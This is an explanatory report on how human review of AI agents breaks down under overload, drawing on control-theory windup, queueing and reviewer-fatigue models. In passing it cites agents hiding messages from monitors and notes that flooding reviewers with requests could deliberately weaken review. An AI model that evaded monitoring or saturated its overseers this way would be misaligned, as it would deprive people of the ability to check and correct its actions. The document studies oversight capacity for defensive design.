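# What happens to human oversight of AI agents when reviewers reach capacity

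## Human review of AI agents and the meaning of saturation

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and filling in forms. People oversee agents by approving, correcting or auditing their actions. This takes reading time, and agents can now produce work far faster than the people responsible for it can read it. Oversight is saturated when reviewers receive at least as much work as they can properly check, so sending them more does not increase the amount that gets properly checked.

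*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government's industry department, describes an agent's operation as a loop. The model plans how to make progress, acts using its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Software called the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in. The harness can also pause the loop at a checkpoint until a person approves the next step. An agent fixing a bug in a payroll program might read a dozen files, change three of them, run the tests, find a failure and change a fourth file. A person could check every step, only the finished change, or nothing.

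### Forms of oversight

Most human oversight of agents takes one of four forms. In approval before an action, the agent waits for a person to say yes or no. Sending an action to a person this way is called escalation, and organisations usually reserve it for steps that are costly or hard to undo, such as deleting data or spending money. In review of finished work, a person reads the agent's result before it takes effect. Programmers have long reviewed each other's work this way through pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase that someone reviews before they are merged. In a sample audit, the work takes effect at once and a reviewer later examines a fraction of it. In alert response, an automated monitor checks everything the agent does and alerts a person only when something looks wrong.

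Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that regulators and engineers conflate control with oversight. They define control as operational measures, taken before or while a system runs, that aim to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterward or at the level of policy and governance, and it works by detecting failures, repairing them or changing incentives. By these definitions, approving a command before it runs is control, and auditing last week's logs is oversight. An anomaly alert is oversight that needs an accompanying control, because it prevents nothing unless somebody can then stop the system. The distinction depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. In Manheim and Homewood's example, a company can describe an automated production line with human quality inspectors either as a machine whose output people check or as a single system that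 includes those people.

In everyday usage, "oversight" covers both approvals and audits, which does little harm as long as readers remember that a backlog affects the two differently. An agent must wait for approval before it acts, so a reviewer who falls behind delays it. Auditors examine actions that have already taken effect, so nobody is kept waiting when they fall behind.

Manheim and Homewood also warn about systems that include a person only as a formality, with no real provision for that person's judgment. They are describing bad design, but overload can cause the same problem in a well-designed system, because a reviewer with too much to read may start rubber-stamping, or approving without real examination.

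### The capacity condition

How much is too much? Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions such as patent offices and courts, writes the limit as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each item takes at the depth the institution requires, and C is the total reviewer time available. Reviewers can examine every item substantively only while V × L ≤ C.

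Suppose an organisation has one reviewer, its agents produce a load of 1,000 items a day, and a proper check takes two minutes. Working eight hours without a break, the reviewer has a capacity of 240 items a day. The organisation would need five reviewers to check everything.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but L depends on how much review someone decides each item requires. A manager can make the inequality hold at any load by deciding that thirty seconds is enough. C also varies, since tired or overloaded reviewers get through less. Naito calls the condition "an uncalibrated hypothesis" about institutional capacity and does not estimate its terms for any real institution. The condition is best used to compare review load with capacity, and it does not predict what reviewers will do when the load exceeds capacity.

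### What gives way

Something has to, and there are four candidates: waiting time, attention per item, the share of items reviewed, and the inflow of work.

If every item must wait for a proper two-minute check, the lone reviewer ends the first day with a backlog of 760. After five days the backlog is 3,800, and a new item waits nearly sixteen working days. If the reviewer must instead clear the queue every day, each item gets about 29 seconds. The reviewer could also keep to two minutes per item and let 760 items a day go through unread. Or the agents could slow down to 240 items a day, and the organisation would give up three quarters of what they could have produced. Institutions do sometimes choose to limit the inflow. Naito reports that in 2026 the preprint server arXiv began limiting each submitter to two submissions a month.

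An overloaded office will probably combine all four responses, but managers can see some much more easily than others. A growing backlog is easy to notice because the oldest item has a date on it and the people waiting complain. Managers also notice throttled agents, because output falls short of what they paid for.

Items can go unreviewed by choice or by default. A company that decides to check one item in four, and writes that down, has a sampling policy that anyone can inspect and dispute. If its software instead approves any request left unanswered for an hour, the company may also end up checking one in four, but without anyone choosing that rate or even knowing it.

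When reviewers pay less attention to each decision, the records barely change. An approval given after 29 seconds leaves the same log entry as one given after two minutes. Timestamps help a little, but they show how long a page was open, not whether anyone read it. The best evidence Naito offers comes from patent examination, where promotion reduces the hours an examiner may spend on each application. After promotion, examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are on average less likely to be valid, but a count of completed applications would show none of these changes.

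The damage also stays hidden because an institution sees only the errors its reviewers detect, and its corrections can respond only to those. If V items go through review in a period, a fraction p of them contain an error, and reviewers detect a fraction d of those errors, then the institution sees V × p × d errors and misses V × p × (1 − d).

In a hypothetical but plausible case, 5% of items contain an error, and a two-minute check catches 80% of the errors in the items reviewed. At 240 items a day, the reviewer checks them all, catching about ten of the 12 errors and missing about two. If the load rises to 1,000 items a day and the reviewer checks a random 240, there are 50 errors a day. The reviewer still catches about ten, but about 40 get through, roughly seventeen times as many as before.

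Skimming can be even more misleading. If the reviewer skims all 1,000 items and detection drops to 20%, the reviewer again catches about ten errors and 40 get through. But the rejection rate has fallen from 4% to 1%, so a manager could reasonably conclude that the agents are getting better.

### How much work agents now produce

Software companies publish the clearest figures, because their tools count every change. Anthropic (2026), explaining why it replaced its source control (the software that stores and merges changes to code), reported an average of about 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure is closer to a peak than an average. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes a chart in the company's post that shows about 17,000 merges per weekday in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September.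 Even at 17,000 a day, the load rose almost sevenfold in about four months.

If reviewers spent two minutes on each change, which is quick for reading code, May's workload would have required ten or eleven people reading full time. The workload in early September would have required about 70 people, and the peak day about 125.

When load grows that fast, hiring more reviewers seems likely only to delay overload. Naito shows that if load grows at a compound annual rate g and capacity is fixed, multiplying capacity by κ delays overload by only ln κ / ln(1 + g) years. At 30% annual growth, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years. Anthropic's merges doubled roughly every six weeks between May and early September, so at that rate doubling its reviewers would have delayed overload by about six weeks. The company also says that each bottleneck it removes immediately leads to more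 code, which suggests that adding review capacity would itself increase the load.

Merge counts measure how many changes were merged, not how closely anyone reviewed them. They do make it unlikely that the additional changes were left waiting for review, since changes stuck in a queue do not get merged. Anthropic's Claude Code team, which keeps its code in a separate repository, is under similar pressure. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, calls manual line-by-line review at this pace "incredibly difficult if not impossible" and reports that the team moved most of the reading to machines.

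Anthropic is an extreme case because it both makes a coding agent and is one of that agent's heaviest users. Honeycomb, a software company, is a more ordinary one. Its *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 70 as engineers adopted AI tools. Reviewing 70 changes would take one person a morning at two minutes each, but nearly nine people a full day at an hour each. Whether Honeycomb's reviewers are near saturation therefore depends almost entirely on how much reading a change needs, which merge counts don't show.

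According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the typical Anthropic engineer in the second quarter of 2026 merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Where engineers review one another's work, each also has eight times as much code to read.

These figures don't reflect how abruptly overload can arrive. Reid and colleagues list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that can emerge when several agents interact, along with agents that hide messages to one another to evade monitoring and communication between agents that drifts beyond what people can follow. For example, if an agent escalates one action every two minutes and each decision takes two minutes, one person can keep up with exactly one agent. Starting nineteen more takes moments, and requests then arrive twenty times faster than the reviewer can answer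 them. The reviewer may be saturated before finishing the first request, whereas a patent office facing a surge of filings has weeks to notice.

The comparison with patent offices fails in another way, this time in the supervisor's favour. Naito's argument that overload will persist depends on an open population of submitters that the institution cannot control. A company running its own agents decides how many to start, so saturation is to some extent its choice, though perhaps not a deliberate one.

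### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits and monitor its operation for anomalies. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya also says they must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

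These duties do not apply yet. According to National Law Review, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Whether Article 14 covers an agent depends on how the agent is used.

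Naito objects that mandates of this kind set out what reviewers must do but not how review capacity is to keep pace with volume. That seems fair, although the word "effectively" may place some limit on reviewers' workload, since a regulator could argue that a person with 29 seconds per decision is not effectively overseeing anything.

### The question of overcorrection

Engineers have closely studied integrator windup, a fault in which a controller keeps adding up past error while its output is stuck at maximum, then pushes too hard after the disturbance has passed. An overloaded review office can look similar. Unchecked work piles up, something goes badly wrong, and managers who had been letting everything through begin to block everything. But a thermostat still measures the temperature when the heater is at full power, whereas reviewers who run out of time also lose sight of the errors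 they are supposed to correct. It is therefore an open question whether saturated oversight stores up error and then overcorrects, or fails in some other way.

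## How a saturated controller builds up error and overcorrects

A thermostat is a simple case of feedback control. Somebody chooses a target, say 21 °C. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and the difference between the target and the measurement is the error. The controller converts the error into a command for an actuator, which in central heating is the valve that lets hot water into the radiators. The room warms up, the sensor measures again, and the loop repeats.

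The simplest rule, proportional control, opens the valve in proportion to the error, so a room two degrees too cold gets twice as much heat as a room one degree too cold. This rule never quite reaches the target. At 21 °C the error would be zero, the valve would close and the room would start to cool. The temperature therefore settles a little lower, where the remaining error holds the valve open just far enough to replace the heat the room loses. *Feedback Systems*, a university textbook (Åström and Murray, 2020), gives an example in which proportional control closes only half the gap. Doubling the gain, which is the strength of the response to a given error, cuts the remaining error from 50% to 33%. A gain five times the original cuts it to 17%, but at eight times the system becomes unstable.

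To get rid of the remaining error, engineers add a running total of past error. With e for the error and u for the command, the formula is:

u(t) = kₚ e(t) + kᵢ ∫₀ᵗ e(τ) dτ

The proportional term, kₚ e(t), depends on the current error. The integral term, the running total multiplied by its own gain kᵢ, grows while the room is even slightly too cold and shrinks while it is even slightly too warm. It stops changing only when the error is zero, so if the loop settles, it settles on the target. Engineers call the combination PI control. Many controllers can also respond to how fast the error is changing, but most leave that out. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler and turbine units in Guangdong, in which 94.4% of the controllers used only PI control.

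### When the actuator reaches its limit

On a very cold morning, the valve may open fully and still leave the room below 21 °C. The error stays positive, so the integral term keeps growing. The formula doesn't include the valve's limit, so the command can climb to two or three times what the valve can deliver, even though the excess adds no heat.

When the room reaches 21 °C, the integral term is far too large, and it shrinks only while the error is negative, that is, while the room is too hot. The valve stays fully open until the command drops back below the limit, so the temperature overshoots. This is called integrator windup. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Proportional + Integral Control* attributes the overshoot to "the energy stored in the integrator".

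Windup is the most often documented fault of integral control in buildings, according to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), which simulates a common case. The heating shuts down from 22:00 to 06:00, but the controller stays on with its target at 21 °C. For eight hours it adds up an error that it can't reduce because the heating is off. When the heating restarts, the valve opens fully and stays open too long, so the room overheats for a sustained period. The preferred remedy is to switch the controller off along with the heating.

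Åström and Murray show the same thing in a car with cruise control. Five seconds into the simulation, the car meets a 6° hill, the throttle reaches its limit, and the car slows down. At 25 seconds the car is back at the chosen speed, but the command is still above what the throttle can deliver, so the car overshoots and does not settle until 40 seconds.

### A ten-day surge

In both of those cases, the controller temporarily can't reach its target. *Anti-Windup in PID Control* (Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues, 2026) also describes a case where an outside disturbance pushes the actuator to its limit and then goes away. By then the integral term has grown so large that recovery takes much longer than it would have without saturation. This case most closely resembles a review team hit by a burst of bad agent actions.

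Suppose agents attempt d faulty actions a day and reviewers block u actions a day, at most 10. The number of faults that get through is f = d − u, and the organisation tolerates two a day. A stored error z changes by 0.5(f − 2) each day and sets the number of blocks, u = min(10, z). The example omits a proportional term to keep the arithmetic short. If reviewers block more actions than there are faulty ones, the extra blocks hit sound actions, so f = −2 means they blocked two actions they should have allowed.

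At the start, d is 8 and z is 6. The reviewers block six actions, two faults get through, and nothing changes from day to day. Then d jumps to 20 for ten days and returns to 8. The last two columns show the same surge with z capped at 10, so u always equals z.

| Day | d | z at start of day | u | f | Capped z (= u) | f with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 20 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 6 | 14 |
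| 2 | 20 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 20 | 24 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 20 | 28 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 20 | 32 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 20 | 36 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 44 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 8 | 48 | 10 | −2 | 10 | −2 |
| 12 | 8 | 46 | 10 | −2 | 8 | 0 |
| 13 | 8 | 44 | 10 | −2 | 7 | 1 |
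| 20 | 8 | 30 | 10 | −2 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 8 | 10 | 10 | −2 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 31 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 32 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

From day 2 the reviewers are at their limit. Ten faults a day get through, eight more than the target, so z rises by 4 a day and reaches 48 by the end of day 10. The agents are back to normal on day 11, but z must fall below 10 before the reviewers ease off, and it falls by only 2 a day. So the reviewers work at full strength for 20 more days and block 40 sound actions. With the cap, they work at full strength for one more day and block two sound actions.

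The cap makes no difference during the surge, when 104 faults get through either way. Between days 11 and 30, however, the capped team is back near its target and lets through about 34 faults, while the uncapped team lets through none. An organisation that considers a fault much worse than a wrongly blocked action might therefore prefer the windup, although it would do better to set a stricter target.

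### How engineers prevent windup

*Integrator Windup and How to Avoid It* (Åström and Rundqwist, 1989) reviews several ad hoc remedies that control engineers already had and sets out a general procedure that unifies their ideas. The main methods still in use are clamping, conditional integration and back-calculation.

Clamping caps the stored term, as in the capped columns of the table. It takes little computation and has no settings to adjust. The name causes some confusion because *Integrator Anti-windup*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, uses "clamping" to mean conditional integration.

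Conditional integration stops adding to the stored error under certain conditions, most simply whenever the actuator is at its limit. That simple version fails in the worked example. The stored error reaches 12 at the end of the first day of the surge, and the pause freezes it there. Because 12 is still above the limit when the surge ends, the pause never lifts, and the reviewers block two sound actions a day forever. In *Handin 4*, a Lund University course exercise, students must construct a counterexample of this kind, in which the system comes to rest with a lasting error. A better rule also takes the sign of the error into account, and stops adding only when the new error would push the command further past the limit. The stored error can then drain from 12 to 10 to 8, and full strength lasts two days after the surge.

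In back-calculation, the total keeps running but the controller subtracts part of the excess at every step. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) traces the method to Fertik and Ross in 1967, and Caparroz and colleagues call it the most widely used in industry. Their update rule is, in words and symbols:

new integral term = old integral term + kᵢ Tₛ e + (Tₛ / Tₜ)(u_actual − u_commanded)

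Tₛ is the time between updates, and u_actual is what the actuator delivers. While the command is within the limits, u and u_actual are equal and the last term is zero. When the command exceeds the upper limit, the last term becomes negative and reduces the integral term at a rate set by the tracking time constant, Tₜ. With a Tₜ of ten days, the reviewers in the example would stay at full strength for eight days after the surge. With a Tₜ of two days, z would level off at about 18 instead of reaching 48, and the reviewers would stay at full strength for two days. With a Tₜ of one day, the result would be the same as with the cap.

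A common rule of thumb for PI controllers sets Tₜ to kₚ / kᵢ. In simulations by Caparroz and colleagues, the best value for temporary disturbances was always shorter than that, and in one example a better choice reduced the total error by 38%. If Tₜ is too short, however, the controller discards its stored error too readily, and a noisy measurement can reset it. They found no method that was best in every case. When the target was out of reach, the wrong choice could produce up to 15 times as much error as the best one.

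All these methods deal with what happens after saturation. According to the Illinois slides, anti-windup prevents the overshoot but leaves the slower response, which results from the actuator's physical limit. If that response is too slow, engineers have to redesign the system. In the example, only more reviewers or fewer faulty actions could have reduced the 104 faults.

### The parts of a controller in a review team

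Most parts of a control loop have a clear counterpart in human oversight. The target is the rate of faults an organisation tolerates, whether or not anyone has written it down. The error is the number of known faults above that rate. Managers and the escalation rules they write are the controller, because they set how strictly reviewers check. The actuator is reviewers' working time, which has a hard daily limit.

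The integrator is harder to find. It must grow while faults exceed the target, carry over from day to day, make review stricter as it grows, and shrink when faults fall below the target. Rules can meet the first three conditions, but they don't shrink when faults fall, so they act as a ratchet. After an agent deletes the wrong table, a manager may require approval for every deletion, and ten incidents may leave ten such requirements. All ten remain after a quiet week, and review stays stricter until somebody decides to remove them.

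Grievances resemble a controller's accumulated error a little more closely. Angry customers and embarrassed executives press for stricter checks, and the pressure can build up over a bad month. But it fades with time, even if faults never drop below the target. In control terms, the pressure behaves like a leaky integrator, which winds up less than a perfect one.

The best match for a controller's accumulated error is probably a target that carries its shortfall forward. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a scheme for governing companies' AI agents, proposes an error budget B = (1 − SLO) × N, where N is the number of decisions in a period and SLO, the service-level objective, is the share that should be free of faults. As faults use up the budget, the agents lose autonomy and more of their work goes to human review. For 30,000 decisions a month and an objective of 99.8%,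 the budget is 60 faults. In the worked example, the 60th fault gets through on day 6. The scheme would then be sending more work to reviewers who had been at their limit since day 2.

An organisation that deducts the overrun from next month's 60 will still be strict in a month when the agents may be behaving normally. Cancelling the overrun at the end of the month avoids this because it resets the integrator manually.

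Even with a suitable integrator, one difference between a review team and a heating system is that reviewers can block an action without reading the request. An overloaded team can refuse everything or let every request expire, which takes almost no time. It is as if the heating had a second valve with no upper limit. The team would then block too much during the overload, even without any stored error.

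A bigger problem is that the table assumes the organisation counts every fault that gets through, whereas a saturated team misses many of them. Suppose that from day 2 to day 10 the organisation learns of only one fault in five. Ten get through each day but it counts two, which equals the target. Because the overloaded team misses the other eight, the stored error stays at 12 instead of winding up, and after the surge full strength lasts two days instead of 20.

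But hidden faults can come to light later. If an audit uncovered all 72 in this case as the surge ended, they would add 36 to the stored error and bring it to 48, the same as in the table. If the audit took place two months later, the reviewers would spend 17 days at full strength long after the agents had returned to normal. Anyone looking for windup in real records should therefore note when an organisation discovered its faults as well as when they happened.

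People can also look ahead, while a PI controller works only from present and past error. Managers often know why faults rose. If the cause was a bad model update that the supplier has since withdrawn, they can drop the extra checks the same day. Windup seems more likely where the tightening is automatic or where nobody has the authority to reverse it.

### Why a backlog is not enough

A backlog belongs to the plant, control engineers' word for whatever is under control, because it is work waiting for attention and does not by itself make anyone stricter. It is therefore not the integrator, although a graph of a growing queue would look very much like a graph of z. Control engineers distinguish windup in the plant from windup in the controller. *Windup prevention when using Davison's approach to disturbance rejection* handles controller windup with simple structural changes and adds further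 dynamic elements to the controller only for plant windup. Johansson, in a lecture at KTH in Stockholm, likewise notes that both controller and plant states can grow large once the feedback loop is open.

A team with a backlog keeps working at full capacity for days or weeks after a surge, which can look like overcorrection from outside. But the queued items still need reading, and if the reviewers keep to their usual standard, their decisions are correct, though late. In the worked example, the reviewers make wrong decisions. Hours worked and queue length look the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires measuring the share of sound actions that reviewers reject.

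A backlog can become part of the controller if someone makes the strictness of review depend on it. Suppose a manager adds an approval step for every week that the queue stays above some limit. This rule is a true integrator, and an especially bad one, because each new step lengthens the queue. But a long queue seems at least as likely to lead people to lower their standards, which is the opposite of windup.

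### Published uses of the idea

No published work on AI oversight appears to have applied integrator windup to the people who review agents' actions. The closest work, *The CASE Framework*, applies anti-windup to the agents themselves. In it, Telukunta and colleagues argue that refusals and failed attempts pile up in an agent's context, the text the model works from, and lead it to retry repeatedly. They propose trimming or resetting that record. For human reviewers they use cybernetics instead, arguing that people need tools that sort and summarise the work to match the variety of things agents do. Reid and colleagues do write about saturated oversight, and they propose a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. This limits what reaches the actuator but has no term for past error.

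Controllers that accumulate past error are common in the software around AI systems, though. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) adjusts thresholds at the end of each day, raising them when errors exceed a target and lowering them when errors fall below it. This is effectively integral control, and it relies on learning the correct answer every day, which an overloaded review team could not do. *RAudit* (2026) applies a full PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller to checking the reasoning of language models. It warns that the framework is only an approximation, because these models are not the linear, unchanging systems that control theory assumes. Human reviewers are not linear or unchanging either, so the theory only approximates their behavior too.

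*AGENTCAP* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, keeps an agent's trust score low long after the anomalies that reduced it. Each agent starts with a score of 0.8. An anomaly cuts the score by 30%, while a normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Two anomalies in a row bring it down to 0.392, at which point the agent loses permission to write. The agent then needs 111 normal outcomes in a row to get back to 0.8. This strictness persists by design, but it cannot wind up without limit because the score always stays between 0 and 1.

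Windup can also make a system too lax. Some training methods penalise a model for breaking a safety constraint, with a penalty that depends on past violations. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), the basic version of the penalty "simply integrates the constraint". *SPPID* (2026), a related method for optimisation under constraints, adds anti-windup because the stored term would otherwise fall without limit while the constraint was comfortably met. The worked example would behave the same way if z could go below zero. After thirty days without faulty actions, z would be −28. If the agents then went back to eight faulty actions a day, the reviewers would not block any of them for ten days.

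### Testable predictions

If saturated oversight does wind up, the pressure for stricter review should climb fairly steadily while reviewers are at their limit. A single jump after one shocking incident would suggest an ordinary reaction to bad news. An organisation could track the pressure through how far errors exceed an error budget, the number of open demands for new checks, or the dates on which managers added escalation rules.

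The theory also predicts that reviewers will stay too strict after the agents' faults have subsided. Testing this takes two measurements, because a high rejection rate can mean either strict reviewers or bad agents. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors among the items for review and recording how many the reviewers catch, which shows whether they are too lenient. To find out whether they are too strict, an organisation would also have to plant actions it knows to be sound and count how many the reviewers block. That number should stay high after the agents' fault rate has returned to normal.

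Finally, the excess should grow with the length of the saturation. In the worked example, a five-day surge leads to ten days of unnecessary full strength, a ten-day surge to 20, and a 20-day surge to 40. With the cap, the excess lasts one day in every case. IEEE's *Windup* says the severity also depends on the integrator's gain and on how far the command exceeds what the actuator can deliver. The gain has little effect on the duration here, because it governs both how fast the stored error builds up and how fast it drains. Halving the gain shortens the 20 days of unnecessary full strength only to 18.

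This link between how long the overload lasts and how long reviewers stay strict afterward would be the best evidence for distinguishing windup from a simple scare, which could also leave reviewers strict for a while. But longer overloads usually do more damage, which may justify a longer response. A fair comparison would therefore use episodes that did similar harm but kept reviewers at their limit for different lengths of time.

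The predictions would fail if reviewers became more lenient as the load rose and returned to normal as soon as it fell. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), which models reviewer fatigue, and *Queue & AI* (2026), which models congested queues, give reasons to expect at least the rise in leniency.

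## What queueing and fatigue models predict instead

Suppose that reviewers never tire and never change their standards, so that overload only makes work wait. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, covers this case. Its simplest standard model, called M/M/1, has one reviewer and an unlimited queue. Items arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour. Review times also vary at random, and a busy reviewer completes μ items an hour on average. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is:

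W = 1 / (μ − λ)

If a reviewer can check 10 items an hour and 8 arrive an hour, an item spends an average of half an hour in the system, including six minutes of review. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, the average is two hours, and at 9.9 it is ten hours. Going from 8 to 9.9 arrivals an hour adds less than a quarter to the load but makes the delay twenty times as long, even though the reviewer still has enough time to check everything. Items queue because arrivals bunch together and the reviewer can't save idle minutes from a quiet hour for a busy one.

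The same steepness makes small cuts in load valuable. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several agents sharing one person who can answer at most one question per period. In its example, two coding agents have stopped to wait for the same person, and one is asking which time zone defines a business day in a sales report. If an agent asks something it could have worked out from material it already has, it may delay a question that only the person can answer. For the reviewer who receives 9.5 requests an hour, removing 1.5 unnecessary requests an hour would cut the average time from two hours to 30 minutes.

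Once arrivals exceed capacity, the queue keeps growing and the formula no longer applies, but the backlog is still easy to calculate. If 12 items an hour arrive for 40 hours and the reviewer can handle 10 an hour, the backlog grows by two an hour and reaches 80. The last item to arrive then waits about eight hours. If arrivals fall to 8 an hour, the reviewer clears the backlog in another 40 hours, and the queue returns to its usual few items without overshooting.

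Recovery time depends heavily on how busy the reviewer normally is. If arrivals fall only to 9.5 an hour, the same backlog of 80 takes 160 hours to clear. A team that runs close to its limit will therefore still be behind a month after a one-week surge, even if nobody did anything wrong.

The model assumes that work keeps arriving however long the queue is. This assumption fits finished work and audits better than approvals, because an agent waiting for approval usually can't send another request. Twenty waiting agents can then leave at most twenty requests in the queue, and the overload shows up as idle agents.

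### Reviewers who tire

Turan's simulation drops the assumption of steady attention. A guard, which is software that gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100, allows actions below a threshold and escalates the rest. The reviewer catches a dangerous action with a probability that depends on ℓ, the number of escalations so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of reviews a person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, half of them by the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onward. The count never goes down, so the model doesn't include recovery through rest.

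Turan tested the guard on 125 hand-labelled coding-agent actions: 42 safe, 52 that needed approval and 31 that the guard should block. Many are deliberately hard, such as a deletion command that looks alarming but only removes files the computer can download again. The guard receives a penalty of 50 points for allowing an action it should block, 5 for allowing one that needed approval, and 1 for escalating a safe one. Allowing all 125 actions would add up to 1,810 penalty points, while escalating all of them would add up to only 73. If the reviewer never tired, the guard should therefore escalate nearly everything.

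A reviewer who tires changes the answer:

| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With C = 25, escalating 80 actions instead of 125 stops about 12 more of the 83 dangerous ones. But even the best threshold at C = 25 does slightly worse than a reviewer with twice the stamina who sees everything and lets 39% through.

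Turan assumed the fatigue curve and tested no human reviewers, so these results are not evidence about people. The model also assumes that reviewers start out perfect, so it probably understates how much real reviewers would miss. The labels are open to dispute too, because three language models playing reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately with each other, and their majority verdict matched Turan's label 74% of the time.

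Turan describes the result as a direct consequence of the assumed fatigue, but it also depends on a guard that can tell risky actions from safe ones. Suppose the dangerous actions are spread evenly and the guard picks 80 of the 125 at random. Under the same formula, about 59% of the dangerous actions get through, compared with about 52% if the guard escalates everything, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one in five. Escalating less is safer only if the actions left out are much safer than average, so an organisation with a poor guard would make things worse by escalating less.

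The model also implies that anyone who can inflate the volume of requests can deliberately weaken review.

### Deferring to someone whose accuracy changes

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system decides, case by case, whether to answer by itself or pass the case to a person. Most methods assume that the person's accuracy is constant. FALCON, the method that Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, propose, assumes instead that the person first warms up and then tires. During the warm-up, accuracy after n cases is:

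w(n) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) × (n / n_peak)²

After the peak it falls along an S-shaped curve:

w(n) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k(n − n_mid)])

w₀, w_peak and w_base are the starting, highest and lowest accuracy, n_peak is the case at which accuracy peaks, n_mid is the midpoint of the decline, and k sets how steep the decline is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 images, the expert's accuracy starts at 80%, reaches 95% after five cases, then falls to about 73% at the hundredth case and close to 50% by the 150th.

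FALCON's decision rule uses the current image and the number of cases the expert has already handled. Sending the expert a case raises that number by one, so each decision affects how reliable the expert will be later. The system learns by trial and error to maximise accuracy over the whole session while keeping the expert's share of the cases within set limits. The competing methods use the same threshold whether the expert is fresh or tired.

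Zhang and colleagues averaged accuracy over every possible division of work between the AI and the expert. On four image datasets, FALCON beat the best competing method by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points. On a dataset with 100 kinds of object, with training matched to each fatigue pattern, its lead grew from 0.8 points when the experts barely tired to 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue.

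The experts in these tests were also simulated, although one check used the decline from a published study of radiologists. The model resets fatigue to zero at the start of each session to represent a night's sleep. It therefore assumes full recovery by the next morning, and the results can't confirm that assumption.

FALCON also has a substitute for the tired expert. The AI answers instead, and on the 100-object dataset it is right 65% of the time. A review team may not have such a substitute, and in Turan's setting an action that skips the reviewer gets no further check. Sparing a tired reviewer makes much more sense when something else competent can do the checking.

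One version of the system in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) learns from sequences of past answers how an expert's accuracy tends to change, rather than assuming a curve. It also tracks whether the expert has been right recently. The researchers simulated experts from the accuracy records of three people who had sorted small photographs into ten categories, and the system beat a method that does not account for changes over time by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points. When they replayed the three people's actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though 200 answers per person were too few to show that the smallest gain was real.

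Most of the improvement came from learning when the decline usually happens. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when an expert had an unexpected bad spell, because the system had no other sign of it.

The system gets feedback on the expert's accuracy only from cases it passes to the expert. If it has nearly stopped passing cases on, it can't detect that the expert has recovered. An organisation that routed agents' actions this way could go on bypassing its reviewers after they had rested and the load had fallen. Oversight would then stay too weak after the overload, which is the opposite of overcorrection. To detect recovery, Mou and colleagues suggest passing the expert an occasional case.

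### When overload feeds itself

An ordinary overload in a large computer system ends when the spike in demand ends, but in a metastable failure the system's useful output stays low even after the shock has passed (Haeberlen, 2025, *Modeling Metastability*). *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) sets out a general framework for these failures.

Such a failure needs a trigger, such as a burst of traffic, and a sustaining effect that keeps the overload going. The most common sustaining effect is the retry, in which a program that gets no reply in time sends its request again. A slow server then receives more requests for the same amount of useful work, which slows it further. Huang (2022) counted 21 metastable failures in a search of more than 600 public incident reports. They most commonly lasted between four and ten hours, and retries sustained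 more than half of them.

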